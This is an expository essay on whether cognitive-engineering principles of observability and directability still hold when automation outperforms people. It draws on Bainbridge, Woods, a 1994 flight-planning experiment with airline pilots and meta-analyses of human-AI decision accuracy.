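# Team-player principles for automation when the machine is more competent than its human partner

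## What the team-player principles say and what they assume

Cognitive systems engineering is a research tradition that studies and designs people and machines as a single system for thinking and acting. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods named it in a 1983 article, when computers were taking over the running of industrial plants and aircraft and the first expert systems were offering advice to doctors. Over the next twenty years, its researchers worked out rules for machines that share work with people, and they called a machine that follows these rules a team player. A team player shows what it is doing and what it will do next (observability) and lets people redirect it while it works (directability). It also behaves predictably, helps keep everyone's picture of the situation up to date, and leaves the human engaged enough to step in.

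The researchers were writing about a capable human expert working with a narrow machine that failed in odd ways. Programs now play chess and Go better than any person, language models outscore doctors on some diagnostic tests, and programmers supervise software agents that write code for them. A rule that lets people overrule the machine is useful when the people are usually right. When the machine is usually right, the same rule may make results worse, or it may still be worth having for reasons other than accuracy. Hospitals, software firms and regulators have to decide which is the case. The older texts are a good place to start because they give reasons for their rules, only some of which still apply when the machine is more competent.

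### The machine that delivers answers

Woods's 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies* already contains the tradition's central worry in full. It describes a hypothetical computer consultant. The user starts a session, and the program determines which data it needs. The user finds the data and types them in. The program then produces a solution, sometimes with a justification, and the user accepts or overrides it. Woods observed that designers of such programs put their effort into the solution and treated the user as an afterthought, which left the user to gather data and filter out bad answers. Some designers worried that doctors would not accept the output. Two of them proposed letting doctors enter the facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use those facts.

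The makers of this consultant judge it by whether its answers are "usually" correct. Woods explained in a footnote that this means the program alone is right more often than its intended users would be alone. So from the start, the literature included a machine that was better on average than its user. Woods objected that the makers should instead measure whether the joint system, the human and the machine together, does better than either could alone. Researchers now call this complementarity. Woods thought the pair unlikely to beat the machine alone and, citing a model by Robinson and Sorkin, warned that it might do worse.

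Part of the trouble is that the person is responsible for the outcome but can overrule the program only in principle. In practice, the person can only accept or reject its output. Woods called this the responsibility-authority double bind and expected people to fall into one of two habits. Some would always reject the output, finding or inventing reasons to call the program unreliable. Others would never override it, because they would have too much to lose if they were wrong. Referral to a human specialist usually avoids the problem, because the specialist takes over responsibility along with the case.

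Filtering the machine's answers is also hard in itself. Woods described it with two quantities from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling signals from noise. Sensitivity measures how well the person separates right machine answers from wrong ones. The response criterion measures how much evidence the person wants before rejecting an answer. In 1985, very little was known about how well people do on either measure.

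Some simple arithmetic, which is not Woods's own, illustrates the warning. Suppose the machine is right in a share p of cases. The person rejects a share h of its wrong answers and corrects each of them, but also rejects a share f of its right answers and spoils each of those. The pair is then right in p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h of cases, which is more than p only if h/f is greater than p/(1 − p). If the machine is right 90% of the time, a person who catches half its errors must spoil fewer than one in 18 of its right answers for the pair to do better than the machine alone. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the limit is one in 198. It is harsh to assume that every mistaken rejection does damage, but relaxing the assumption changes only the numbers, and the person still has to be better at telling wrong answers from right ones as the machine improves.

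People who only filter may also lose the skill that filtering requires. Woods quoted a complaint from circuit design about a layout program that did everything except the last five wires, which it left to the engineer. The engineer did not know why the program had put anything where it was, so had to think through the entire problem from the beginning.

Woods proposed a different kind of advice. Studies of people advising other people had found that in poor sessions the adviser acted much like the hypothetical consultant, asking for facts, thinking, and announcing an answer, often to a problem slightly different from the client's. In better sessions, the adviser and client shared control and worked out together what the problem was. A machine modelled on these sessions would criticise the user's plan, warn of side effects and point out missing preconditions. The user would treat its output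 as evidence and stay in charge.

### Watching a machine that does the job better

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had described the same difficulty two years earlier in the control rooms of process plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, she pointed out that a designer who automates a plant because its operators are unreliable still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Because skills decay without practice, an operator who takes over in an emergency is out of practice just when the plant needs someone better than average. Operators also have to watch the plant, but vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up their attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display.

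One of Bainbridge's ironies applies directly to a machine that outperforms its operator. Management installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The computer processes more factors, and faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can at most judge whether its decisions seem acceptable in some broader sense. Bainbridge asked which decisions the operator should accept if human judgement was inadequate for the job, and called the monitor's task impossible.

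Bainbridge also noted that what later writers would call observability can reduce efficiency. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even when these are not the most efficient. The loss is small when the machine is slightly better than its operator, but it grows with the gap between them, and holding a far better machine to a human pace could lose most of the advantage it was installed for.

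### The rules

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that designers should build in two properties from the beginning, observability and directability. Observability means that users can follow what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and can relate both to the process it controls. Directability means that users can redirect the machine fluently when they recognise a need to intervene. Both properties rest on the claim that investigators tend to blame human error when a joint human-machine system performs badly, even though many such systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate poorly. The definition of directability assumes that users will recognise when they need to intervene.

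Two years later, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), again including Woods, gave the rules a broader basis in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*. They began with how people coordinate in conversation, relay races and traffic, then turned to machines. On their account, joint activity exists where the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. The parties must enter a Basic Compact, an often tacit agreement to work together that obliges anyone who is dropping out to tell the others. They must also be predictable to one another, be able to redirect one another, and have common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and keep repairing as the work goes on.

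Their example is a two-car convoy. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and lives nearby, so Bob follows her. If Alice has not explicitly agreed to lead, she may turn down several side streets, and Bob may conclude that she is lost and give up, leaving her to circle back and look for him. If she has agreed, she drives more slowly and does not take the shortcut.

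Even experts can fail to notice or correct the actions of automation that breaks these rules. Klein and colleagues recounted a simulator study by Sarter and Woods in which air traffic control switched pilots to a parallel runway after they had programmed altitude limits for their approach. When the pilots entered the new runway, the flight computer deleted the limits without telling them, although the limits still applied and a human colleague would have kept them. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the 14 who did notice could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

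The same four writers, joined by Robert Hoffman, also turned the chapter into ten challenges for designers, a list that *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) still uses as a reference point. The challenges fall into four groups. Two concern readability and require a machine to act predictably and make its status and intentions obvious. Two require it to model what its human partners are trying to do and to interpret their signals. Three concern steering, which includes taking direction, negotiating over goals and treating every plan as open to revision. The last three concern maintaining the teamwork by honouring the Basic Compact, directing attention to what matters without flooding people with alarms, and limiting the effort that coordination takes. Directing attention matters in cases such as wing icing, where an autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift so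 smoothly that the crew learns of the trouble only when the autopilot nears its limits, and then has to take over late and unprepared.

### The partner they had in mind

Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation in existence or on the horizon could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They thought future agents might at best join a team as a young child can, with a literal-minded grasp of language, poor anticipation and no feel for nuance. In the list of ten challenges, the comparison is to "a young child or a novice". They also compared automated assistance to a five-year-old who helps with the dishes. The adult no longer has to wash them but has to watch the child, which may not be less work.

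The comparison is more about working together than about skill at the task. A machine can plan routes expertly and still be no better than a five-year-old at noticing that its partner is confused, so better performance alone does not make the comparison obsolete. But machines have moved closer to humans in both respects. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, applies Bainbridge's lessons to systems that converse fluently and may be more skilled than humans. Its recommendations are still close to those of 2004: people should stay in the loop, the system should be intelligible, and the human should direct the machine.

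Researchers have never agreed that "team" is the right word for people working with machines. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart imagined it as an extension of its user. Ben Shneiderman now defends Engelbart's side and wants "supertools". William Clancey had objected to Klein and colleagues that machines are assistants at most, but they kept the team vocabulary because they thought it would help designers avoid coordination surprises. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a thread in a human factors society's forum, includes both the complaint that machines lack robust mental models and the counterexample of search-and-rescue dogs, which nobody expects to think like people. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on the question,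 *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), with Klein among the contributors. *What's in a Name?* (2026) notes that use of the term AI "teammate" has outpaced the evidence for it. The dispute matters less to the principles themselves than its intensity suggests, because a person needs to see what a powerful tool is doing, and to be able to stop it, about as much as with a colleague.

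### Four reasons for the same rules

These writers give their reasons in passing and often several at a time. Pulled apart, there are four.

Sometimes the reason is that the human judges better. Klein and colleagues described a web service that could find the fastest route, the shortest, or one that avoided highways, but not the least confusing one. They wrote that the human's grasp of nuance has to compensate for such gaps. A flight-planning experiment from 1994 is the classic evidence for this reason. Of the four reasons, this one is the most vulnerable to improvements in the machine, because once the machine's judgement overtakes the person's, overrides begin to do more harm than good.

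Woods's test needs only the weaker claim that the human and the machine make different mistakes. Woods thought the assumption of an incompetent user "almost always unwarranted", because human and machine typically have partial and overlapping expertise. A person who is worse than the machine on average can still add something, depending on where their mistakes fall and whether anyone can tell, case by case, whom to believe. Woods saw the first difficulty, that a person who works out a separate answer and compares it with the machine's may provide only redundancy when the pair needs diversity. The second difficulty, knowing whom to believe, is the filtering problem again.

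Other rules are needed for coordination, whichever partner is more competent. In the convoy example, Bob shouldn't correct the route because only Alice knows the way, but she must still signal turns and wait at the lights because he is driving the second car. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues built a design method on this point. They separated two meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency (the machine can manage the task alone) and self-directedness (it is free of outside control). They argued that as machines gain both, attention has to shift to how their work and people's work depend on each other. Both sides have to support this interdependence. For example, a person who could help a robot navigate can't do so if its navigation software doesn't accept outside guidance.

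But interdependence is often a choice. Alice could drive Bob home, and without a second car they would not need the signals. Klein and colleagues quote Woods as saying that it is not cooperation if "either you do it all or I do it all". So the coordination reason is strong wherever people remain in the work, but it doesn't help us decide whether they should remain.

The last reason is that the human answers for the outcome and sets the goals. Bainbridge expected people to stay in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them, which is a matter of legitimacy rather than performance. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* recommends a clear hierarchy with the human in charge, to make explicit who is accountable. It concedes that this does not always produce better outcomes and that machines may be more accurate at prediction and diagnosis.

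Woods had identified a weakness in that argument in 1985, which is that making someone accountable for a decision does not make them able to judge it. If the responsible person cannot tell a good machine decision from a bad one, or does not dare to act on the difference, the hierarchy leaves them in the double bind and makes them convenient to blame. People can set goals more reliably than they can check answers. Someone who cannot check a route, for example, can still choose the destination and rule out the motorway. Klein and colleagues described a mechanism for this called policies, which are explicit limits on what an agent may do. Policies are enforced from outside the agent, so a faulty agent cannot exempt itself and a person can tighten the limits without changing its code.

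The same rule can require quite different things depending on which reason supports it. The first column of the table below covers both reasons that concern error.

| Rule | To catch the machine's errors | To coordinate the work | To keep people answerable and in charge of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Reasons a person can check, at a pace a person can follow | The next action and its timing | Enough to see which goals the machine is pursuing, and at what risk |
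| Directability | Replacing the machine's answer | Changing the order or division of tasks | Setting goals, setting limits, stopping the work |
| Predictability and common ground | Knowing where the machine tends to fail | Knowing what each partner will do next | Agreeing on what counts as success |
| Basic Compact | A warning that a case is beyond the machine | Notice before dropping out | Notice that the machine cannot or will not pursue the goal as set |
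| An engaged human | Skill at the task itself | Awareness of the current state of the work | Time and authority to make a real decision |

The requirements in the first column are the most demanding, because they impose the burden Bainbridge described. They are also the ones that become hardest to justify as the machine gets better. Even if none of them applied, the machine would still have to meet most of the requirements in the other two columns.

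### Three ways to be more competent

How much a machine's greater competence matters depends on what it is better at. In the mildest sense, it is better on average, which is what Woods meant by "usually" correct. The person may still do better in large groups of cases, so the second reason still holds, but the first holds only within those groups. An override is then worth having if people can recognise those cases, but harmful if they use it everywhere.

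In a stronger sense, a more competent machine is better than the person on every kind of case. No kind of case is then left to hand over to the person, though the machine still makes occasional mistakes, and a second opinion might catch some of them. Many in the tradition deny that any machine is this competent, arguing that all machines stay brittle, performing well on foreseen cases and failing suddenly on others. Woods (2025), in a set of lecture slides titled *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, holds that misbehavior has greater consequences when software is more capable, because people delegate more authority to it. In support, Woods cites a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents in which flight crews played a central part in sorting out misbehaving automation. These events are good evidence that automation fails and that people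 sometimes rescue the situation. But they cannot show how often crews would have made an ordinary flight worse by stepping in, which matters as much as how often they help when the machine is superior.

A machine can also be more competent in a third sense, by knowing better what people want. This is different from skill at the task, since the route service could have been excellent at finding routes and still failed the traveller who wanted a simple drive. Most of the texts assume that people know the goal better than the machine does. Bainbridge left the operator to judge whether the computer's decisions were "acceptable", which presumes that the operator had some idea of acceptable that the computer lacked. A machine that predicted people's preferences better than they could state them would also weaken this assumption, and would make it tempting to let the machine fill in the goals. Its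 accuracy would not settle who should have the authority to choose them. The machine would still be guessing on Bob's behalf, and Bob would end up in the wrong street if it guessed wrong.

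## Flight planning: an expert human beside a brittle machine

Airliners rarely fly exactly the route their airline planned, because crews and ground staff keep amending it in flight as storms move, runways close and passengers fall ill. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested a computer planner for this work with 30 airline pilots. The planner could search through far more routes than a pilot could, but it treated weather forecasts as certain. It therefore did better than unaided pilots on some problems and worse on others, so the experiment helps show when human judgement is worth using.

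### Three versions of one planner

The planner showed a map of the United States with current weather and a one-hour forecast. Pilots could lay out up to four routes on it, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and most economical altitudes for each.

The researchers built three versions. In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes by clicking on navigation points in sequence. The constraints version added a search tool that let pilots set the most turbulence and rain they would accept and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as a case opened, calculated to avoid all turbulence and rain.

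Each version went to ten pilots, chosen at random. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They trained on their version for about an hour and a half, then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. Every pilot could ignore the computer and draw a route by hand. All three versions were therefore directable, as the team-player principles use the term, but they differed in how much the computer proposed and when.

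| Case | Choice counted | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Computer's route, close to the storm but reasonable | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | Southern route, slower and less economical | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Computer's poor route between two severe storms | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
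| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | Southern route, longer but safer from the storm | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

### What the pilots gained and lost by sketching

In Case 1, all 30 pilots went north around a line of thunderstorms, but six of the ten sketching pilots left a wider margin than the computer did. Their spoken comments suggest why. A pilot building a route leg by leg must decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north a little longer. To decide, he zooms in, sees how close the next leg runs to the forecast storm, and starts to wonder what happens if the forecast is wrong. Of the 20 pilots with access to computer-generated routes, 18 looked at a finished line on the national map and decided it was fine.

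Layton and colleagues considered all of these northern routes reasonable. They had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they admitted that they had not predicted the difference. As designers, they had overlooked the uncertainty in this case much as the pilots in the automatic group did.

In Case 2, sketching led some pilots to choose a worse route. A solid line of storms blocked the way. There were tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south, but the southern end of the line looked smaller, which made south tempting. Four sketching pilots went south, using about 3% more fuel and arriving about eight minutes later than they would have by the northern route. Three of the sketching pilots never opened the map of winds. The computer automatically included the winds in its calculations, and only one of the 20 pilots who could get a route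 from it went south.

### How pilots came to accept a poor route

The researchers chose Case 3 because the computer would plan it badly. Storms covered much of the way from Cheyenne to San Antonio, some with tops at 43,000 feet, well above the aircraft's ceiling of 33,000. With its default settings, the computer proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. The forecast map showed the gap staying open, but summer storms in Texas are volatile and the two could have merged. A western route was better, and the computer would propose one if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain. Part of the problem was therefore the goal it was given, which ruled out slight discomfort and did not account for the chance that the forecast was wrong.

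Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group accepted the eastern route the computer suggested, but only after examining it. One of them, called A9 in the paper, first compared it with the original flight plan. He then sketched a western route, but rejected it when he found moderate turbulence forecast over the last third of the flight. That left the computer's suggestion, so he took it. At the debriefing he said he would have preferred to go west.

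Several pilots in the automatic group went through the same steps. They rejected the western route on a single criterion without comparing the two routes overall, and they didn't examine the eastern route as closely. They could also have fixed the fault they found. C8, a pilot in the constraints group, found moderate turbulence on a western route, raised the altitude of one leg to avoid it, and then chose a western route.

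Researchers now call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. Layton and colleagues thought the related label "overreliance" was too shallow because it gave designers nothing to fix. Their more specific account complicates the principle that an engaged human will catch the machine's errors. In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one general direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group. By that measure the automatic group was the most engaged, yet it made the largest number of poor choices. Its pilots were exploring alternatives when they needed to examine the machine's suggestion.

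Sketching did not guarantee a good plan either. One pilot who sketched arrived at the poor eastern route unaided. At each point he chose the next leg that kept him further from the nearest storm, and he never compared east with west overall. He too said afterwards that west was clearly preferable. Another went around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. The researchers concluded that "keep the person involved" was too simple a rule. The result depends on whether the design leads people to look at the right information when they are choosing.

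Case 4 was different because neither the pilots nor the computer had a clearly correct answer. An isolated storm near Dallas was drifting northeast. The shortest way around it was to the north, but pilots usually prefer to pass upwind of a storm. Here that meant going south, which took three more minutes and about 2% more fuel. Ten of the 30 pilots thought the extra safety was worth it. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right, so they argued that designers should let people create their own alternatives. Their argument would apply even to a planner that never misjudged a storm, as long as people differ over how much fuel a safety margin is worth.

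### How much groups of ten can show

Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The comparison is between four pilots in a group of ten and one in another group of ten. The 1994 article gives significance tests for the route choices in Cases 1 and 2 but none for the split in Case 3. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small groups, indicates that chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide between the sketching and automatic groups about 30% of the time. The higher count is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and the lower count with a rate from under 1% to about 45%.

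Pilots in the automatic group may also have accepted the computer's suggestion in Case 3 more readily because they had already seen it make two sound ones. The researchers picked Case 3, a single weather pattern, for its difficulty, so it can't show how often such patterns occur.

The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for the size of its effect. The spoken protocols show how particular pilots reached the poor route, and the much clearer results of Case 1 fit the same explanation. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) also reports the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Dispatchers plan flights from the ground and, according to Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans*, share legal responsibility for every flight with the captain.

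*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) covers both the pilots and the dispatchers. Smith and his colleagues found that a computer suggestion that arrives early in a person's own work on a problem can change how that person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. They concluded that a poor suggestion can push the person strongly towards a poor decision. Keeping a person in the loop is the usual safeguard against a brittle machine's errors, and their finding means that the machine can weaken this safeguard.

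### When planning first is worth the cost

Suppose an airline must choose between having its pilots plan routes themselves and showing them the computer's suggestion at the start. Cases 2 and 3 give rough error rates for a worked example, which is only illustrative because each rate comes from ten people and one case.

A case is ordinary if the computer's suggestion is good, as in Case 2, and brittle if it is poor, as in Case 3. In ordinary cases, pilots who plan for themselves make a fuel error 40% of the time, while pilots who start from the suggestion make none. In brittle cases, pilots who plan for themselves make a storm error 10% of the time, compared with 40% for pilots who start from the suggestion. If a share b of cases are brittle and a storm error is w times as bad as a fuel error, planning first adds an expected loss of 0.4(1 − b) from wasted fuel and time and avoids an expected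 loss of 0.3bw from storms. It is better overall when b is greater than 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3w).

If the two errors are equally bad, planning first is worthwhile only when more than 57% of cases are brittle. An airline would do better to stop using a planner that poor. The threshold falls to about 12% if a storm error is ten times as bad as the other error, and to about 1.3% if it is 100 times as bad.

So even if a planner is right in 98 cases out of 100, the airline may still do well to make its pilots work without the planner's suggestions, depending on how bad the outcomes are in the other two cases. A route between two severe storms is certainly worse than arriving eight minutes late, but a crew that chooses it on a screen does not necessarily fly into a storm. Crews keep watching the weather and can change course again, as several of the pilots said they would. This makes w hard to estimate,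 and the decision to withhold suggestions is sensitive to its value.

The small groups also make these thresholds uncertain. If planning first prevented storm errors in 10% of brittle cases rather than 30%, the threshold for w = 100 would be 3.8%, and if it prevented none, planning first would never be worthwhile.

The case for having people plan first weakens as the machine improves. If the machine's suggestion is poor in only one case in 1,000, a storm error has to be more than about 1,300 times as bad as a fuel error before planning first is worthwhile. Some failures are that serious, but the case then depends entirely on rare disasters and on evidence that people who plan first catch them. That evidence becomes harder to collect as the failures become rarer.

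### Getting the benefit of both

The example treats the airline's choice as all or nothing because the experiment did. The sketching pilots never saw a suggested route, and no group planned a route first and then saw the computer's. A pilot who worked in that order might notice the headwinds in Case 2 and still examine the storms in Case 3 carefully, or he might abandon a good plan for a bad suggestion.

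In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder describe a planning tool that lists an enemy force's possible moves. They read the flight-planning results as a sign that people are less vulnerable to a poor suggestion if they explore the problem before seeing the suggestion. They examined this question in their own evaluation with military planners, and researchers have also studied it in medical diagnosis.

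Layton and colleagues also suggested that the computer could offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. It could also warn when a route ran too close to a developing storm, or refuse to suggest such a route. A simple distance rule would be enough for either, even in a planner that could not reason about uncertain forecasts. The researchers did not test these ideas, and they saw a risk that a pilot might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were poor.

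Software for airline dispatchers now works much like the automatic version. Aerospace America describes Flyways, a system that proposes new routes as new data arrive, often ones the dispatcher would not have considered. The dispatcher accepts or rejects each proposal, and the software learns from the decision. After a rejection, Flyways prompts the dispatcher for a reason, such as the weather. This lets dispatchers pass on what they know, but it collects explanations only from those who reject a route. The Case 3 pilots who took the eastern route by default also had reservations, and such a system would have recorded their choices as approval.

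## What 106 experiments found about people working with AI

Woods's test of a joint system needs scores for the human alone, the machine alone, and the two together on the same task. The flight-planning experiment had only four cases, too few to supply them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that reported all three. They found 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, of which 74 qualified. These papers describe 106 experiments and yield 370 comparisons, because many experiments tested several conditions.

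The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices and writing code. The researchers put the results on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64. This is the relevant comparison when law or ethics rules out leaving the task to the AI. But the pair underperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.23.

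| Comparisons included | Number | Pair against its better member (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.65 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Making decisions | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

The results depended most on which partner was better alone. On average, the pair scored higher than the human alone when the human was the better partner, but lower than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results varied widely around these averages, and the pair beat its better member in 44% of the decision results scored by accuracy.

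The gain in creating content is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but it differs reliably from the loss in decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is more naturally divided between a person and an AI. A person can supply the idea for a picture or document and let the AI fill in the routine parts. By contrast, in most of the decision experiments, the human and the AI each made the entire decision, and then the human chose between the two.

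In more than 95% of the systems, a person had the final say after seeing the AI's output. This design resembles the computer consultant that Woods criticised in 1985, whose user could only accept or override a finished answer. The experiments therefore provide much evidence about that design but little about the alternative Woods preferred, a machine that criticises the user's own plan. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, a common remedy, made no significant difference on average. However, an explanation of a single answer is a narrow form of observability, since it doesn't show what a machine is doing over time or what it will do next.

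### Hotel reviews and birds

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), one of the pooled studies, shows both patterns. Online workers tried to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Other workers identified birds in photographs with an AI that was also right 73% of the time. People alone scored 81%, and people working with the AI scored 90%.

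Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They may be right, but the figures also have a simpler explanation. Because the human decides last, the pair's score is the human's own score plus whatever the advice adds. Advice added nine points in the birds task, where people already scored higher than the AI, so any improvement was enough for the pair to beat both. It added 14 points in the reviews task, but the AI was 18 points ahead of people there, so the advice would have had to add more than that.

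Cabrera and colleagues also tried warning people where the AI was weak. They had simulated the AI, so they could make it fail more often on certain items, such as reviews with many exclamation marks. On each of these items, one group of workers saw a note saying how often the AI was right about items of that kind. In the birds task, people could tell two similar woodpeckers apart unaided, but did worse when they saw only the AI's answer. The notes brought their accuracy back up.

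In the reviews task, the notes gave workers one of the things common ground is supposed to provide, knowledge of where the machine fails, but made no clear difference to their accuracy on the reviews the notes described. Workers could have used the notes without any skill at spotting fakes, because if the AI is right about only 20% of a certain kind of review, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answers on the two weak kinds and accepted the rest would have scored 87%.

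### The arithmetic of overriding a better machine

A person can correct many of a machine's errors and the pair can still score lower than the machine alone. Suppose a machine is right 95 times in 100, and a person corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers. The person fixes 2.5 answers in 100 and spoils 4.75, so the pair scores 92.75%. With a machine that is right 99 times in 100, the same person would lower the score to 94.55%.

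| Per 10,000 cases | Machine right 95% of the time | Machine right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the person corrects | 250 | 50 |
| Right answers the person spoils | 475 | 495 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 34% | 9% |
| Pair's accuracy | 92.75% | 94.55% |
| Break-even rate of wrong overrides | 2.6% | 0.5% |

The break-even rate comes from rearranging the condition that illustrated Woods's warning. If the machine's error rate is e and the person catches a share c of its errors, the pair does worse than the machine alone when the person wrongly overrides more than c × e/(1 − e) of the machine's right answers.

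A better machine still improves the pair's score, but the loss caused by the person grows from 2.25 points to 4.45. Even with a perfect machine, this pair could score only 95%, because the person would still override 5% of its answers.

A sensible person would presumably override a better machine less often. Signal detection theory can estimate how much that would help, usually by assuming that the evidence follows a normal distribution. Under that assumption, a person with the same sensitivity who always required the ideal amount of evidence before overriding would raise the 95% machine to about 95.4% and the 99% machine to about 99.01%. Overriding less often would keep the person from making the results worse, but it would also remove almost all of the benefit. The person would catch only about one in 40 of the better machine's errors.

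In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version of the break-even rule for yes-or-no decisions. They assume that the AI is more accurate than the human and that whenever the two agree, their shared answer is final. Under these assumptions, the pair is more accurate than the AI alone if and only if more than half of the human's overrides are right. An organisation that later learns the correct answers can therefore check whether overrides are helping by counting how many were right.

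The researchers checked their conditions against seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The pair beat its better member in the three sets where the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, but not in the four where the AI was more accurate. In one of those four, radiologists reading knee scans corrected 66% of the AI's errors, more than the imaginary person above. But they also overrode 20% of its right answers, above the 16% at which the pair would have matched the AI, so the pair scored 77% while the AI alone scored 80%.

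In the four sets where the pair failed, it failed mainly because clinicians held on to their own mistakes, which is the opposite of automation bias. Clinicians who started with the wrong answer switched to a right AI only 16% to 41% of the time, while those who started with the right answer kept it against a wrong AI about 85% to 91% of the time. Campagner and colleagues attribute such failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but these figures, which come from their own counts, suggest otherwise.

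### When a weaker partner can still help

A person who is less accurate than the machine can improve its results only by being right where it is wrong. Suppose the machine is wrong in 5% of cases and the person in 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, so a person who always knew which answer to trust could reach 99% accuracy. If the correlation between their errors is 0.4, both are wrong in about 4.5% of cases, and the best possible accuracy drops to 95.5%. At a correlation of about 0.46, the person is wrong in every case where the machine is wrong and cannot raise accuracy above the machine's 95%.

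Even when the person's and the machine's errors are independent, it is difficult to choose which to believe. They would disagree in 23% of cases, and the person would be right in only four of every 23 disagreements. Always siding with the machine would be a good policy, and improving on it would require some way to tell which four cases were the exceptions.

A partner's confidence can help show whether its answer is right if the partner is less confident when wrong. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study rules that combine each partner's answer and confidence level into one final answer. They argue that no such rule can beat the better partner once the correlation between the partners' errors passes a certain threshold. Below that threshold, the possible gain depends on how much the partners differ in their ability to tell when they are likely to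 be wrong.

They tested this on 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers. Pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2% over their better member, while those above it gained 0.3%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Among the pairs below the threshold, the third whose members differed least in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy gained 2.1%, and the third whose members differed most gained 5.8%.

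The tests support the general pattern better than they support the formula for the threshold. Guo and colleagues derived that formula for partners who are barely better than chance. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The bounds also do not cover discussions in which partners reach an answer neither had at the start.

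These results are a reason to want one part of the Basic Compact, that the machine warns people when a case may be beyond it. But a warning helps only if someone acts on it properly. Guo and colleagues used a formula to weigh the two confidence levels, whereas in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people usually had to weigh them themselves.

### Whether people could learn to do better

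Perhaps the experiments gave people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 74 papers to check this. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback, accounting for 98 of the 370 comparisons.

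The pair performed 0.17 below its better member without feedback and 0.12 above with feedback, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers: a gain of 0.30 when there was feedback and a loss of 0.31 when there was none. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check how reliable the AI is. That would be part of the reason explanations made no difference on average, since most experiments offered no way to check.

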